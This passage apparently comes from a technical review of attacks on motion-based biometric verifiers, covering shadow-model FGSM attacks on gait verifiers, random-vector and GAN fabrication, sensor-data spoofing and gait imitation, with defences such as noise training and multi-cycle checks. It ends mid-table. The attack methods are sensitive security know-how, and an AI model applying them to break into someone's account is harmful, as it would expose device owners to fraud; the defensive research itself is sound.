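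Guo and colleagues carried out a version of that proposal on a deep-learning gait verifier. Their attacker has limited knowledge of the target and no knowledge of the real user. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker submits gait data to the target and records its answers.
2. Using the data and the answers as training examples, he trains his own network, called a shadow model, to answer as the target does.
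3. He runs FGSM on the shadow model, whose gradients he can compute, to turn a window into one that the shadow model accepts.
4. He submits that window to the target and hopes for a false acceptance.

If $x_i$ are the submitted windows, $a_i$ the target's answers and $g_\phi$ the shadow model, the second stage amounts to

$$\min_{\phi} \; \sum_i L\big(g_\phi(x_i),\, a_i\big).$$

The shadow model's training doesn't use the correct labels. If the target wrongly accepts a stranger's window, the shadow model should learn to accept it too, because the attacker wants to reproduce the target's mistakes.

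In the third stage, the attacker repeats a small FGSM step several times:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \alpha \operatorname{sign}\!\Big(\nabla_x L\big(g_\phi(x^{(k)}),\, \text{accept}\big)\Big).$$

The minus sign lowers the loss for "accept". More iterations let the attacker correct the direction between steps, and allow a larger total change unless that is capped separately. They could also weaken the attack if the later steps exploit quirks that the target doesn't share.

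The published abstract reports that the success of FGSM depended strongly on the quality of the shadow model, which depended on factors such as the number of queries the target allowed. The number of FGSM iterations also had an effect, but the abstract doesn't state its direction, and it gives no figures for any of these relationships. The paper is evidence that a query limit matters to this attack, but the abstract doesn't indicate what limit would be low enough.

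### How good the imitation has to be

The linear verifier from the tap attacks shows why shadow-model quality matters. It has 900 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, and an impostor's window starts at −1.2. An attacker who knows only the shadow model's weights moves some readings the wrong way. If the signs agree for a share $p$ of the readings, the score rises by

$$\Delta s = 900 \times 0.02 \times \varepsilon \times (2p - 1).$$

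| Signs that agree | Change per reading needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.067 |
| 90% | 0.083 |
| 75% | 0.133 |
| 60% | 0.333 |
| 50% | No change is enough |

A shadow model that imitates the target poorly can still work if the attacker makes larger changes to the signal, but a check for unusual signals is then more likely to reject the result. The attack depends on how well the shadow model matches the target on the direction of each change. A shadow model could give the same answer as the target on nearly all ordinary windows and still get many of these directions wrong.

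With a cap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shadow model has to get at least five-sixths of the signs right. If the attacker starts out knowing nothing about them, information theory sets a minimum on what he has to learn:

$$900 \times \big(1 - H(\tfrac{1}{6})\big) \approx 315 \text{ bits},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. An "accept" or "refuse" carries at most one bit, and only when both are equally likely. If the target accepts 5% of the submitted windows, each answer carries about 0.29 bits, so the attacker needs at least 1,100 queries. At five seconds per window, that is more than an hour and a half. Real gait models have more regular structure than random signs, and an attacker with plenty of gait data could learn some of it in advance, so the true number could be lower. It could also be far higher, because no training method extracts all the available information.

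Those 1,100 queries would also produce about 55 acceptances, each a successful break-in for one window. If a single acceptance opened the account, the attacker would get in long before the shadow model was ready. The attack makes more sense against continuous verification, where an intruder needs successive acceptances, or when the attacker can query a copy of the system before touching the victim's device.

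Small query budgets cause a further problem because the target rarely accepts a query. With 50 independent queries and a false acceptance rate of 1%, there is a 61% chance that the target refuses them all. A shadow model trained only on refusals can fit them by refusing everything, so its gradient won't lead towards the owner's gait. Seeing the scores would help, since even refused windows would have different scores.

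Some attackers can train an imitation of the target model without querying it. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the target except the activity labels of the available training data. This assumption is reasonable for activity recognition, because the labels mean the same thing for everyone. A verifier's "accept" label, however, refers to one person, so an attacker with no data from that person must learn what the verifier accepts from its outputs, or hope that verifiers trained for different people share weaknesses.

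### What each attacker needs

| | Farinetti | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | Not needed | Not needed |
| Access to the target | An exact score for every query | Answers to a limited number of queries |
| Data from the victim | None, or a recording from another body position | None |
| When the queries happen | During the search for each window | Mainly beforehand, to train the shadow model |
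| Other requirements | The list of features, the victim's user identifier and sensor position | Gait data to submit and a network to train |

Farinetti's search has to start again for every window it alters, so a longer attack needs more queries. Once a shadow model is trained, an attacker can perturb any number of windows without further queries, which suits an intruder who has to pass a check every few seconds.

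### Hiding scores, limiting queries and locking accounts

Guo and colleagues varied the number of queries to see how well the shadow model learned, but neither study is known to have varied any of the other restrictions. Farinetti doesn't count the queries his search used, and he didn't test hidden scores or a lockout.

Hiding the score would stop his search, as it would stop ZOO, unless a single change was enough to pass. Other attacks need only the verifier's decision to accept or refuse. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) evaluates several of these on EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity in the brain. The attacker doesn't know the threshold and can begin with a recording of someone who isn't enrolled. One attack uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries different options and increasingly chooses those that have worked. It needs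 some early successes to learn from, so hiding scores and strictly limiting refusals should protect better together than either does alone.

A limit is useful only if it applies everywhere the attacker can submit queries. Farinetti's users compute their features locally and send them to a server, so an attacker with an edited feature vector doesn't have to wait 2.5 seconds for the next window. He can send the 1,344 queries from the example as fast as the server accepts them. If the server locked the account after ten refusals, he couldn't test even half of the 224 features once. If it allowed ten refusals a day, the 1,100 mostly refused queries for the linear verifier would take more than three months. Neither limit would stop an attacker with an offline copy of the victim's model.

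A lockout is less effective against an attack that needs only a few attempts. Statistical attacks use typical behaviour in a population to imitate a particular victim. Habib, Khan and colleagues found in *Revisiting the Security of Biometric Authentication Systems Against Statistical Attacks* that these attacks need several attempts, and proposed a way to detect them.

Farinetti's search should be easier to recognise than most attacks. Its successive queries differ in only one or two features, and two real windows of walking would almost never match that closely. A server could flag such near-copies after a handful of requests, even without a fixed limit on queries. An attacker could avoid this by adding random noise to the other features, but the noise would also change the score, so he would need more queries to find out which change had helped.

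Locking the account also harms the owner. In Farinetti's system, each request includes an account identifier, which may be just an e-mail address. Anyone who knows it could lock the owner out by sending ten windows of their own walk and having them all refused, without computing a perturbation. Blocking the device that sent the requests would avoid this, as long as the attacker couldn't easily switch to another device or use the owner's.

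## Fabricated signals and training on fakes

An attacker who can send feature vectors straight to a server, as in Farinetti's design, can make them up without a recording of anyone walking. Farinetti's search and the shadow-model attack by Guo and colleagues both altered a window recorded from a real person. An invented window has no original, so the attacker has no perturbation to keep small.

In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) tested the simplest kind of fabricated input, with every feature drawn at random. One type of verifier trained on motion data accepted 24% of these random inputs, but only 16% of samples from real impostors. Adding artificial noise to the training data reduced the acceptance rate for random inputs to 4%. Later studies used generative networks instead of noise, some to train verifiers and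 others to attack them. Their results are only weak evidence of how well verifiers resist small computed perturbations.

### Accepting where nobody has been

A hypothetical verifier uses a single feature, scaled from 0 to 1. The owner's samples lie between 0.2 and 0.3, and everyone else's lie between 0.6 and 0.9. Training puts the boundary at 0.45, halfway between the two groups, and the verifier accepts everything below it. It makes no mistakes on real people, so its false acceptance rate (FAR) and false rejection rate (FRR) are both zero. But it accepts 45% of random numbers between 0 and 1, and most of those it accepts fall outside the owner's range.

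A small perturbation exploits the same gap. An impostor with a sample at 0.6 needs to lower it by only 0.15 to reach the range between 0.3 and 0.45, where no real samples fall but the verifier accepts them as the owner's. A perturbed sample enters the gap from the impostors' side, while a fabricated one can be placed anywhere the verifier accepts.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole of this space the acceptance region. For a verifier $f$ with $n$ features, each scaled to between 0 and 1, it is

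$$A_f = \{x \in [0,1]^n : f(x) = \text{accept}\}.$$

The volume of the acceptance region is the probability that the verifier accepts a uniformly random vector. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of other people's samples that the verifier accepts. Those samples fill only a tiny part of the space, so either number can be large when the other is small.

With many features, the part of the space that the owner occupies almost vanishes. If the owner's samples span half the range of each of 562 features, the box that contains them has a volume of

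$$0.5^{562} \approx 10^{-169}.$$

In practice, a random vector will never land in the region the owner's data occupies, so random guessing would fail if the classifier accepted only vectors close to that data. But training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on its examples, so it can label regions with no examples as the owner's without penalty.

People also differ in how much space their verifiers accept. Zhao and colleagues simulated 50 users and gradually increased the variation in one user's behaviour. That user's FAR and FRR rose slightly, while the acceptance region grew to almost the entire space. More variation among the other users shrank the region, because the verifier had to reject more of the space. Someone who holds a phone in many different ways may therefore be easier to impersonate with random numbers than their FAR suggests.

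### Random vectors against motion data

The motion data came from 30 people, with an average of 343 samples each and 562 features per sample. Zhao and colleagues call it gait data, although it also covers sitting and lying down. They trained four types of verifier for each person and set the threshold where the two error rates on real people were equal. Then they submitted a million random vectors to each verifier, before and after adding the noise to its training data:

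| Verifier | Real impostors accepted | Random vectors accepted | Real impostors, after noise training | Random vectors, after noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 16% | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| Radial support vector machine | 14% | 18% | 14% | 4% |
| Random forest | 9% | 3% | 9% | under 0.5% |
| Neural network | 21.5% | 20% | 17% | under 0.5% |

(The radial version of a support vector machine can draw a curved boundary between the two groups.)

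Individual results varied widely around these averages. Some owners' verifiers accepted nearly every random vector, although their FAR on real impostors was only around 20%. The random forest did best here, but forests are not safe in general. On face data, the forest accepted 78% of random vectors even though its equal error rate (EER) was only 3%.

The attacker needs to know the number of features, their ranges and the victim's account name, and sees only "accept" or "refuse". Hiding the confidence scores, which would stop ZOO, therefore makes no difference. A limit on refusals doesn't help much either when the acceptance region is large. If an account accepts 24% of random vectors, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

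$$1 - 0.76^{10} \approx 94\%.$$

At 4%, it is still 34%. Once the attacker has found a vector that passes, he can resend it, and a verifier that doesn't change will accept it every time. A majority vote over several windows therefore gives no protection unless the server also rejects exact repeats.

Of the four verifiers, only the forest accepted noticeably fewer random vectors when the threshold was raised. The support vector machines and the neural network still accepted a substantial share even at thresholds that rejected almost all of the owner's own samples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the forest's trees, each trained on a different part of the data, give conflicting results in regions without training data, which lowers the forest's confidence. If so, the confidence thresholds that Verma and colleagues put on their forests could work fairly well against random vectors, but the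 same thresholds on a neural network might not.

Verifiers that store a template may avoid much of the problem. Zhao and colleagues used simulated data to test one that compares each vector with the average of the owner's samples. Its acceptance region was close to zero, but its EER was higher than those of the trained classifiers.

### Filling the empty space with noise

To shrink the acceptance region, Zhao and colleagues gave each verifier examples of empty space labelled as impostors. They generated as many noise vectors as there were samples from the owner, so noise made up a third of the training data. If $\mu_i$ is the owner's average on feature $i$, the noise for that feature follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1:

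$$x_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(0.5 + |0.5 - \mu_i|,\; 0.5\big) \quad \text{if } \mu_i < 0.5.$$

If $\mu_i$ is 0.5 or more, Zhao and colleagues subtract the result from 1. For an owner whose average is 0.2, the noise averages about 0.62 and gathers near the two ends of the range, especially the end further from the owner. Most of the noise lies well away from the owner's samples, though Zhao and colleagues describe it as surrounding them.

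The defence had almost no drawbacks on the motion data. The table's figures for real impostors stayed the same for three verifiers and improved for the neural network. These figures also approximate the FRR, because the thresholds put FAR and FRR at about the same value.

However, for motion data, the noise was tested only against attackers who submit feature vectors. An attacker who can feed signals to the sensors' software, but can't reach the features, has to invent raw readings. Zhao and colleagues tried this with random touchscreen swipes and random face images. For swipes, the linear support vector machine accepted 45% of the random traces before noise training and 44% after it. The features of random traces fall in a very small region that the noise almost never reaches. When the researchers added random traces to the training data as well as noise, all four swipe verifiers accepted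 1% of the random traces or fewer.

### Generated impostors

A generative adversarial network (GAN) offers another source of training samples. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an artificial sample, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. They train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

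The discriminator gets better at telling real samples from generated ones, and the generator gets better at producing samples that the discriminator classifies as real. A conditional GAN also receives a label, such as a user's identity, and learns to produce samples that match it.

*iCTGAN* (2022) used three datasets to test random vectors against accelerometer-based gait verifiers, both ordinary ones and ones trained with beta noise. It also proposed a third design that uses a conditional GAN made for tables of features.

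*GANTouch* tested a similar defence on touchscreen swipes. Its main dataset has 117 users, and each decision covers five consecutive swipes. One GAN imitated the owner's swipes and another imitated those of impostors, and the researchers added the output of both to the training data. Besides random vectors, they tested a population attack, which scatters invented vectors around the average of other people's features. The ranges cover four types of classifier:

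| Source of the swipes | FAR with ordinary training | FAR with generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 9–27% | 4–23% |
| Population attack | 24–34% | 9–20% |

The FRR was between 2.9% and 4.5% for all the verifiers, with or without generated samples, so the defence didn't noticeably inconvenience owners. But some verifiers still accepted about a fifth of the invented swipes. This is plausible given how the samples were made. A generator that learns to imitate real impostors has no particular reason to fill the space where no person's data lies. Beta noise does target that space, and in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues it cut the acceptance of random swipe vectors to 3% or less. (They used different swipe data and had much higher clean error rates, so the two defences would need a test on the same verifiers.)

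In *GANTouch*'s averages, the population attack was also more effective than random guessing against every kind of ordinary training. An attacker could compute the necessary statistics from public datasets. A defence that stops uniform random vectors may therefore still fail against better-informed guesses.

Researchers also generate samples of genuine users, mostly because real samples are scarce. In *UserBoost*, Webber, Sturgess and Martinovic (2024) generated wrist movements from a few real gestures of reaching towards a payment terminal, so that a smartwatch owner would have to supply fewer gestures to enrol. If the owner would never make some of the generated gestures, the verifier still learns to accept them. Measuring the acceptance region before and after training on the generated gestures would show whether this matters.

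Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *CNN-based Continuous Authentication on Smartphones with Conditional Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Network*, used generated segments of phone-motion data to train the network that extracts features, and report an equal error rate (EER) of 3.64%. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Deep Feature Fusion for Continuous Authentication with Data Augmentation*, report an EER of 0.01% for a similar design, tested against an attacker who watches the owner and practises the same gestures. Both EERs count only mistakes on samples from real people, so they don't show how often either system would accept fabricated data.

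The term "random attack" also has more than one meaning. *Relative Attention-based One-Class Adversarial Autoencoder for Continuous Authentication of Smartphone Users* reports a FAR of 0.01% on phone motion under a random attack, in which the attackers are other people using a phone in their usual way. The 24% from Zhao and colleagues is for random numbers.

### Fake signatures in the air

Huang, Di Troia and Stamp (2021), in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models and Adversarial Attacks on Accelerometer-Based Gesture Authentication*, used a GAN on the attacker's side. They asked 46 people to hold an iPhone and write a signature in the air 50 times. A signature usually took three to seven seconds, and the accelerometer recorded 100 readings per second. After stretching or shrinking every recording to 400 time steps, they trained a convolutional network to identify the signer. Its best accuracy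 without an attack was 94.1%.

Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who has real users' signatures but no access to the identification network. The attacker trains a GAN on the signatures, and its generator turns 100 random numbers into a fake signature with 400 readings on each of the three axes. The researchers then mixed between 100 and 1,840 fakes into the 1,840 real training signatures and retrained the network. Its accuracy on real signatures stayed between 92.2% and 94.8%, a difference of about 12 of the 460 test signatures.

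This is a test of poisoning, since the fakes went into the training data and the test signatures were real. It measures whether bad training data makes the network worse at recognising its users. Trying to get in with a forged signature would be evasion, for which Huang and colleagues state only that the network achieved "near perfect accuracy", without a table.

The paper doesn't specify how the fakes were labelled, and the meaning of both results depends on it. If each fake was labelled as the user it imitated, the experiment was ordinary data augmentation, and steady accuracy is what one would hope for. If the fakes were labelled as the wrong users, the network resisted real poisoning. If they formed an extra class, the training was closer to a defence, and near-perfect accuracy could mean that the network recognised fakes as fakes. Without that class, the network can only choose among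 46 users, and it is unclear what the right answer to a fake would be, because naming the imitated user would count as a success for the attacker.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the attack was weak. The generated signatures looked too much alike, while real ones varied a great deal. This problem is common in GANs because a generator can fool its discriminator by repeating a few convincing shapes. If a single generator was trained on everyone's signatures, its output may also have resembled a generic signature more than any one person's. The high accuracy is therefore poor evidence of how well the network would detect better forgeries.

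An attacker with this much data might not need a GAN, because he could replay a real signature, which the network would probably recognise as its owner's. A GAN becomes useful if the server rejects exact copies, or if the attacker has too few recordings to last a session.

### Generators that learn from the verifier

The generator in the signature experiment learned to fool a discriminator that classified signatures only as real or fake, so its training did not reward being accepted as a particular user. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) instead trains generators to be accepted by EEG verifiers. One learns directly from the verifier's accept or refuse decisions, using reinforcement learning to produce accepted kinds of output more often. Another, a GAN, gets its gradients from a substitute for the verifier, similar to the shadow model in the gait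 attack.

According to the paper, realistic synthesis of one person's EEG remains an open problem, but an attacker may not need realistic signals if the verifier accepts enough unrealistic ones. Such a generator could search a motion verifier's acceptance region much more efficiently than random guessing, though every round of training would use up queries.

An attacker who has stolen a template has a more direct route. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) considers systems that turn each recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes to represent the person. The attacker trains a decoder to reverse this process, then uses it to rebuild speech or handwritten digits from one of the victim's embeddings. The tap verifier by Benegui and Ionescu also uses an embedding, with 256 numbers per tap. The decoder experiments covered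 only speech and handwriting, so they do not show whether a decoder could rebuild a usable tap.

### Distant fakes and nearby perturbations

Training on fakes can show that a verifier rejects fakes like the ones it has seen. Small computed perturbations differ from beta noise in how far they lie from real data. Suppose an owner has an average of 0.2 on each of 562 features. The mean squared difference between the noise and that average is then about 0.275 per feature, so a typical noise vector lies at an $L_2$ distance of

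$$\sqrt{562 \times 0.275} \approx 12.4$$

from the owner's average. An attack that changes every feature of an impostor's sample by 0.1 moves it by only

$$\sqrt{562 \times 0.1^2} \approx 2.4.$$

The perturbed sample stays close to real data, where the real samples largely determine the verifier's decision boundary. A verifier could therefore learn to reject all the noise far from the real data while its boundary between the owner and the impostor hardly moved.

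Samples from a GAN lie closer to real ones, but they are unlikely to differ from them in the directions most useful to an attacker. In the linear tap verifier, changes in directions chosen from the weights had thirty times the effect of random changes of the same size. A generator could produce thousands of samples around a real window without any of them coming close to the change computed from the weights. The verifier might therefore classify every generated sample correctly and still be just as vulnerable to perturbation.

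Training on fakes may still help. In the one-feature example, noise in the empty space could move the boundary from 0.45 to 0.3, and the impostor at 0.6 would then need a change of 0.3 instead of 0.15. To test whether this happens with hundreds of features, an experimenter would have to compute new perturbations against the retrained verifier and check whether they need to be larger than before. Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly by training on real windows with computed perturbations added. In 2023, *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* still listed retraining on generated data as a countermeasure to investigate.

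Conversely, Zhao and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether defences against small perturbations help against a random vector. These defences try to keep the classifier's answer constant close to a given input, and a random vector isn't close to any such input.

The size of the acceptance region matters for one perturbation attack, the Boundary Attack, which needs a starting point that the classifier already gets wrong. A random vector that the verifier accepts can serve as one, and an intruder could then use the attack to bring that vector close to a sample of his own movement. With an acceptance region of 24%, he would need to try about four random vectors on average to find a starting point. At 4% he would need 25, and below 0.5% more than 200. Noise training would therefore make this attack harder to start, unless the intruder had a recording of the owner.

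## Crafted motion that a person or an app must deliver

In the experiments on taps, daily activities and gait, the researchers passed their altered data straight to the classifier. Someone attacking a real phone first has to get the data to the verifier. He can use software to replace the sensor readings on their way there, which can deliver a computed perturbation exactly but needs a level of access that a thief may not have. He can also move the phone so that its sensors record what he wants. This needs no special access, but a person can't control hundreds of small changes within a second or two.

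Most of the evidence on physical attacks comes from people imitating someone else's walk. *One Cycle Attack* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of imitators to fool the verifiers of 20% to 80% of users within five attempts, depending on the type of verifier. Such results reflect how much people's movements overlap. A verifier that resists imitators can still be fooled by a small computed perturbation.

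### Replacing the readings in software

In *WhiteLie*, Yadav, Maurya and colleagues (2025) built an Android privacy tool that gives apps false data, such as an invented location. It intercepts their requests for data, including accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and returns substitutes. Someone must first grant the tool the elevated access that Android provides for debugging, but it doesn't need full control of the operating system.

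They tested the tool with 70 apps on one model of phone. The apps requested 678 permissions, and the tool supplied false data for 78.32% of them. The apps never used the remaining permissions during the tests, so it is unknown whether the tool would have worked for those. In the test most relevant to motion data, an app used the accelerometer and gyroscope to work out where a person touches the screen. When the tool replaced the readings with constant values, the app's accuracy fell from 81.22% to 5.36%, so the false readings reached its classifier.

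Yadav and colleagues also claim that the tool can bypass continuous verification by feeding the verifier sensor data recorded while the owner was using the phone. They name a gesture verifier and a voice verifier as examples, but report no experiment on either and no false acceptance rate (FAR). This is a replay attack, which needs no perturbation.

Perturbing live readings raises a timing problem that a replay avoids. The attacks on taps computed each change from a complete window of readings, but software that alters a live stream receives the first reading before the last one exists. It could hold the readings back until the window is complete, but the verifier might detect the delay by comparing the readings with the times of the taps. Otherwise, it would need a change prepared in advance that works on many different windows.

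*Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* argues that tampering with a verifier's data usually requires permission to write to its components, and that an attack is pointless once someone has that much control over the device. This is a good objection if the attacker has stolen the phone, but a weaker one if the verifier runs on a server, as when a bank checks motion data sent by its app. A fraudster could then log in to the victim's account from his own phone, where he can give himself any access he likes.

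Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) state in *A-Live* that protected system pipelines limit tampering with raw sensor data. They mention the operating system's sensor framework and trusted execution environments, which are parts of a processor isolated from ordinary software. They make this claim in a single sentence and neither test it nor rely on it. The claim is also compatible with the results for WhiteLie, because WhiteLie changes the readings only when the app requests them, after they have left the protected part of the system.

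To close this gap, the protected part of the phone could sign the readings, so that a server could detect any later change. It could also run the verifier and sign only the decision. Gharib and colleagues propose a similar design as future work, in which a trusted phone checks that a live person is present and sends a signed result to another device. None of this would stop someone who physically moves the phone, because the sensors would then report real motion.

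### Motion made by a machine

A-Live checks whether a live human is handling a phone. It looks for the tiny involuntary movements that muscles produce, which most motion software filters out as noise. For each second of accelerometer and gyroscope data, it computes about 50 features and passes them to about 100 small decision trees.

To collect non-human data, Gharib and colleagues ran automated scripts on commercial device farms, which rent out phones for remote testing. A-Live accepted 9 of 61,000 sessions on Android devices (0.015%) and none of 40,000 on Apple devices. It rejected 0.43% of trials with real people on Android devices and 0.32% on Apple devices. The device farms were probably an easy test, since a script can operate a phone without anyone moving it.

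In a harder test, they mounted a phone on a frame with several electric motors and varied the motors' speed, position and weights. A-Live rejected every motion pattern, but the paper doesn't state the number of attempts, and all three researchers work for the company that developed A-Live. The motors produced general vibration patterns, not a reproduction of a particular person's recorded motion. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a robotic body to do that but didn't build one.

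A liveness check doesn't establish identity, so an intruder holding the phone should pass it. If software added a small perturbation to his readings, most of his natural tremor would remain in the signal, and he might well pass both the liveness check and the verifier. Gharib and colleagues didn't test this combination.

The delivery routes differ in what they require and what could stop them:

| Route | What the attacker needs | What limits it |
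|---|---|---|
| Software on the victim's phone | The phone and debugging access | Signed readings, or a verifier that apps can't reach |
| Software on the attacker's phone | The victim's login details for a service that checks motion remotely | Signed readings |
| A machine that moves the phone | The phone and a motion to reproduce | Mechanical precision and liveness checks |
| A person who moves the phone | The phone and, for imitation, a view or recording of the owner | Control over his own body |

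### One matching gait cycle

Zhu and colleagues started from the observation that imitators rarely reproduce a person's whole walk. But many gait verifiers divide a walk into gait cycles of two steps each and judge each cycle separately, so an attacker needs only one cycle that resembles the owner's.

The researchers rebuilt six verifiers from earlier research. The attacker knew where the owner carried the phone, but had none of the owner's data and received only "yes" or "no" from the verifier. Each motion cycle lasted between half a second and one second, and software stretched it to 100 values.

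The larger of their two datasets was OU-ISIR, a public collection of accelerometer and gyroscope recordings from 744 people aged 2 to 78. They used half of the people as owners and took the attacker's cycles from the other half. They trained each verifier on only 10 to 15 of its owner's cycles.

For the second dataset, 20 students each walked 160 metres with a phone tied to the back of the waist. All were in their twenties, between 165 and 170 centimetres tall, and weighed between 55 and 60 kilograms. Each student then took a turn as the victim while the other 19 watched and imitated the victim's walk, without practising beforehand. Their similar builds probably made imitation easier than it would be for a random stranger.

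The attacker's first attempt is the average of all the cycles collected. If the verifier refuses it, he chooses another cycle at random, with a preference for cycles unlike those that have already failed. The probability of choosing cycle $x_j$ is

$$P(x_j) = \frac{D(x_j)^2}{\sum_i D(x_i)^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance to the nearest cycle he has already tried. If three cycles remain, at distances of 1, 2 and 3, he chooses them with probabilities of 7%, 29% and 64%. This avoids wasting attempts on near-copies of a refused cycle. When the attacker has recordings of imitators, he runs the same search on those.

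Within 10 attempts, the attack succeeded against 15% to 60% of users with recordings of normal walking and 35% to 100% with recordings of imitators. The next table gives the share of users whose verifier had accepted at least one cycle after 50 attempts:

| Verifier | OU-ISIR, normal walking | 20 students, normal walking | 20 students, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 87% | 95% | 100% |
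| Support vector machine | 92% | 85% | 100% |
| Dynamic time warping | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Convolutional network | 72% | 65% | 80% |
| Recurrent network | 58% | 40% | 55% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 57% | 40% | 55% |

(Dynamic time warping compares two signals after stretching them to line up. A recurrent network processes a signal step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps.)

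Much of this success comes from having several attempts at a verifier that already makes many mistakes. The recurrent network had an equal error rate (EER) of about 8%, and Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at that point. If the errors were independent, any five strangers' cycles would include at least one that passes with probability

$$1 - 0.92^5 \approx 34\%.$$

For dynamic time warping, which had an EER of 15.39% on OU-ISIR, the figure is 57%. So an attack doesn't have to be particularly sophisticated to reach a success rate between 20% and 80% after five attempts, although Zhu and colleagues found that their search did better than choosing cycles at random.

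If the recurrent network's errors were independent, an attacker trying 50 gait cycles would succeed against more than 98% of users. On OU-ISIR, the attack succeeded against only 58%, so the errors were concentrated on certain users, as in Eberz's accelerometer gait data.

One accepted cycle also gives the attacker at most about a second of access before the verifier checks again. Software could resend the same cycle unless the verifier rejects exact copies. A human imitator would have to repeat that particular pair of steps, which the attacker in the experiment chose afterwards from recordings of 19 people. In the study, an attack counts as successful if the recordings contain such a cycle, whether or not anyone could produce it on demand.

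### Judging three cycles together

Zhu and colleagues' defence checks three consecutive gait cycles together. It uses a wavelet transform to split the signal into 16 frequency bands, which separates slow movements from fast ones. A recurrent network then processes the three cycles and the bands together. Because the network has learned how the owner's cycles follow one another, matching one cycle well is no longer enough to pass.

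| | One cycle | Three cycles |
|---|---|---|
| EER, OU-ISIR | 8.12% | 7.27% |
| EER, 20 students | 7.39% | 6.99% |

With three cycles, an attacker allowed 50 attempts succeeded against 5% of users in OU-ISIR, 10% of the students with normal walking and 15% with imitation. Elsewhere, the paper gives a share below 10% for all three, which contradicts the 10% and 15% figures. Repeating one cycle three times worked about as well as using three consecutive cycles from the same person.

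The drop in successful attacks is surprisingly large for such a small improvement in EER. If the verifier accepts 7.27% of impostor attempts and the errors are independent, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed against about 98% of users. Errors concentrated on certain users can explain part of the difference, but probably not a fall to 5%. The attack tests may have used a stricter threshold than the one at which the EER was measured, which would also have made the verifier refuse its owner more than 7.27% of the time. Zhu and colleagues do report that judging four or five cycles made the verifier refuse owners far too often at a threshold of 0.5.

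The wavelets may also matter less than the extra cycles. Ordinary recurrent networks became much harder to attack when they too were given three cycles. But the correlation and time-warping verifiers became easier to attack, perhaps because the longer signals added more noise to the comparison.

The linear verifier from the tap attacks shows why a defence that works well against other people's gaits may do nothing against computed perturbations. Suppose it adds up three independent windows before deciding:

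| | One window | Three windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average impostor score | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| Unaltered impostors accepted | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Change per reading needed by an average impostor | 0.067 | 0.067 |

Judging three windows cuts ordinary false acceptances by a factor of more than 80. But it also gives the attacker three times as many readings to change, so none has to change by more than before. The real defence is nonlinear and might do better than this. Testing it would require computing perturbations against the three-cycle network. The wavelet step wouldn't prevent that, because it is linear and a white-box attacker can compute gradients through it.

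### Learning to walk like someone else

Early attempts at live imitation mostly failed. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication* describes one study in which six imitators made five attempts each and received feedback between sessions. None of them got past the verifier, and too much training made their walking more mechanical. In another study, five mime artists imitated four victims. Their best attempt matched 25% of the victim's gait, but the verifier required 50%. *Continuous Authentication against Collusion Attacks* (Lyu, Cai and Wang, 2022) reports that the mime artists' steps became irregular in 29% of their attempts.

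Two walks can look alike and still produce different sensor readings, so looking like the victim may have been the wrong goal. In an earlier study, Kumar and colleagues used a treadmill and feedback from the sensor data to adjust an imitator's gait until the readings matched. This raised the average FAR from 4% to 26% on data from 18 users. *Dictionary Attack on IMU-based Gait Authentication*, by some of the same researchers, gives the number of imitators as one, while Zhu and colleagues give it as two. Either number is too small to show how many people could learn to do this. Zhu and colleagues also consider the attack impractical because the attacker needs samples of the victim's gait and feedback during training.

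The dictionary attack, from 2023, replaces most of the training with a search. Nine people of different builds walked at various speeds, step lengths, step widths and heights of thigh lift, producing 178 gait patterns of at least 100 steps each. Given a sample of the victim's gait, the attacker looks up the closest pattern and asks the person who produced it to walk that way again. The researchers tested the attack on 55 users who carried a phone in their right trouser pocket. They trained 75 verifiers per user, using five types of classifier and every combination of four sensor signals. Using the closest pattern for each victim raised the average FAR from 6–14% to 32–40%.

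An attacker could get the victim's sample from a stolen database or by persuading the victim to install an app that records motion. The imitator must also repeat a pattern closely enough for the attack to work. This is more realistic than repeating a particular gait cycle, because he only has to control four aspects of his walk, and a treadmill could set the speed.

Lyu and colleagues tested how similar people's gaits can become under unusually good conditions. They taught 20 members of an honour guard, all of the same gender and similar in build, a new way of walking with exact instructions for speed, stride and foot height. The participants trained for an hour a day over three months. A verifier that used dynamic time warping then had an EER of 39%, compared with 14.9% on OU-ISIR and 50% for random guessing.

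This is a collusion attack, because the victim learns the same walk as the attackers, which a thief couldn't arrange. Part of the increase may come from comparing such similar people with the much more varied group in OU-ISIR. Even so, after three months of training, the verifier could still tell them apart to some extent.

### Attacks on a recent touch verifier

Newer systems often combine motion with other signals. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a phone's motion-sensor data with the electrical pattern a finger leaves on the touchscreen. The pattern depends on the finger's shape, while the motion data captures how the person presses. With 38 participants, the equal error rate was 1.02% for motion alone, 1.00% for the touch pattern alone and 0.27% for both together.

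They also tested three attacks, each with 100 attempts on each of eight victims:

| Attack | What the attacker does | FAR |
|---|---|---|
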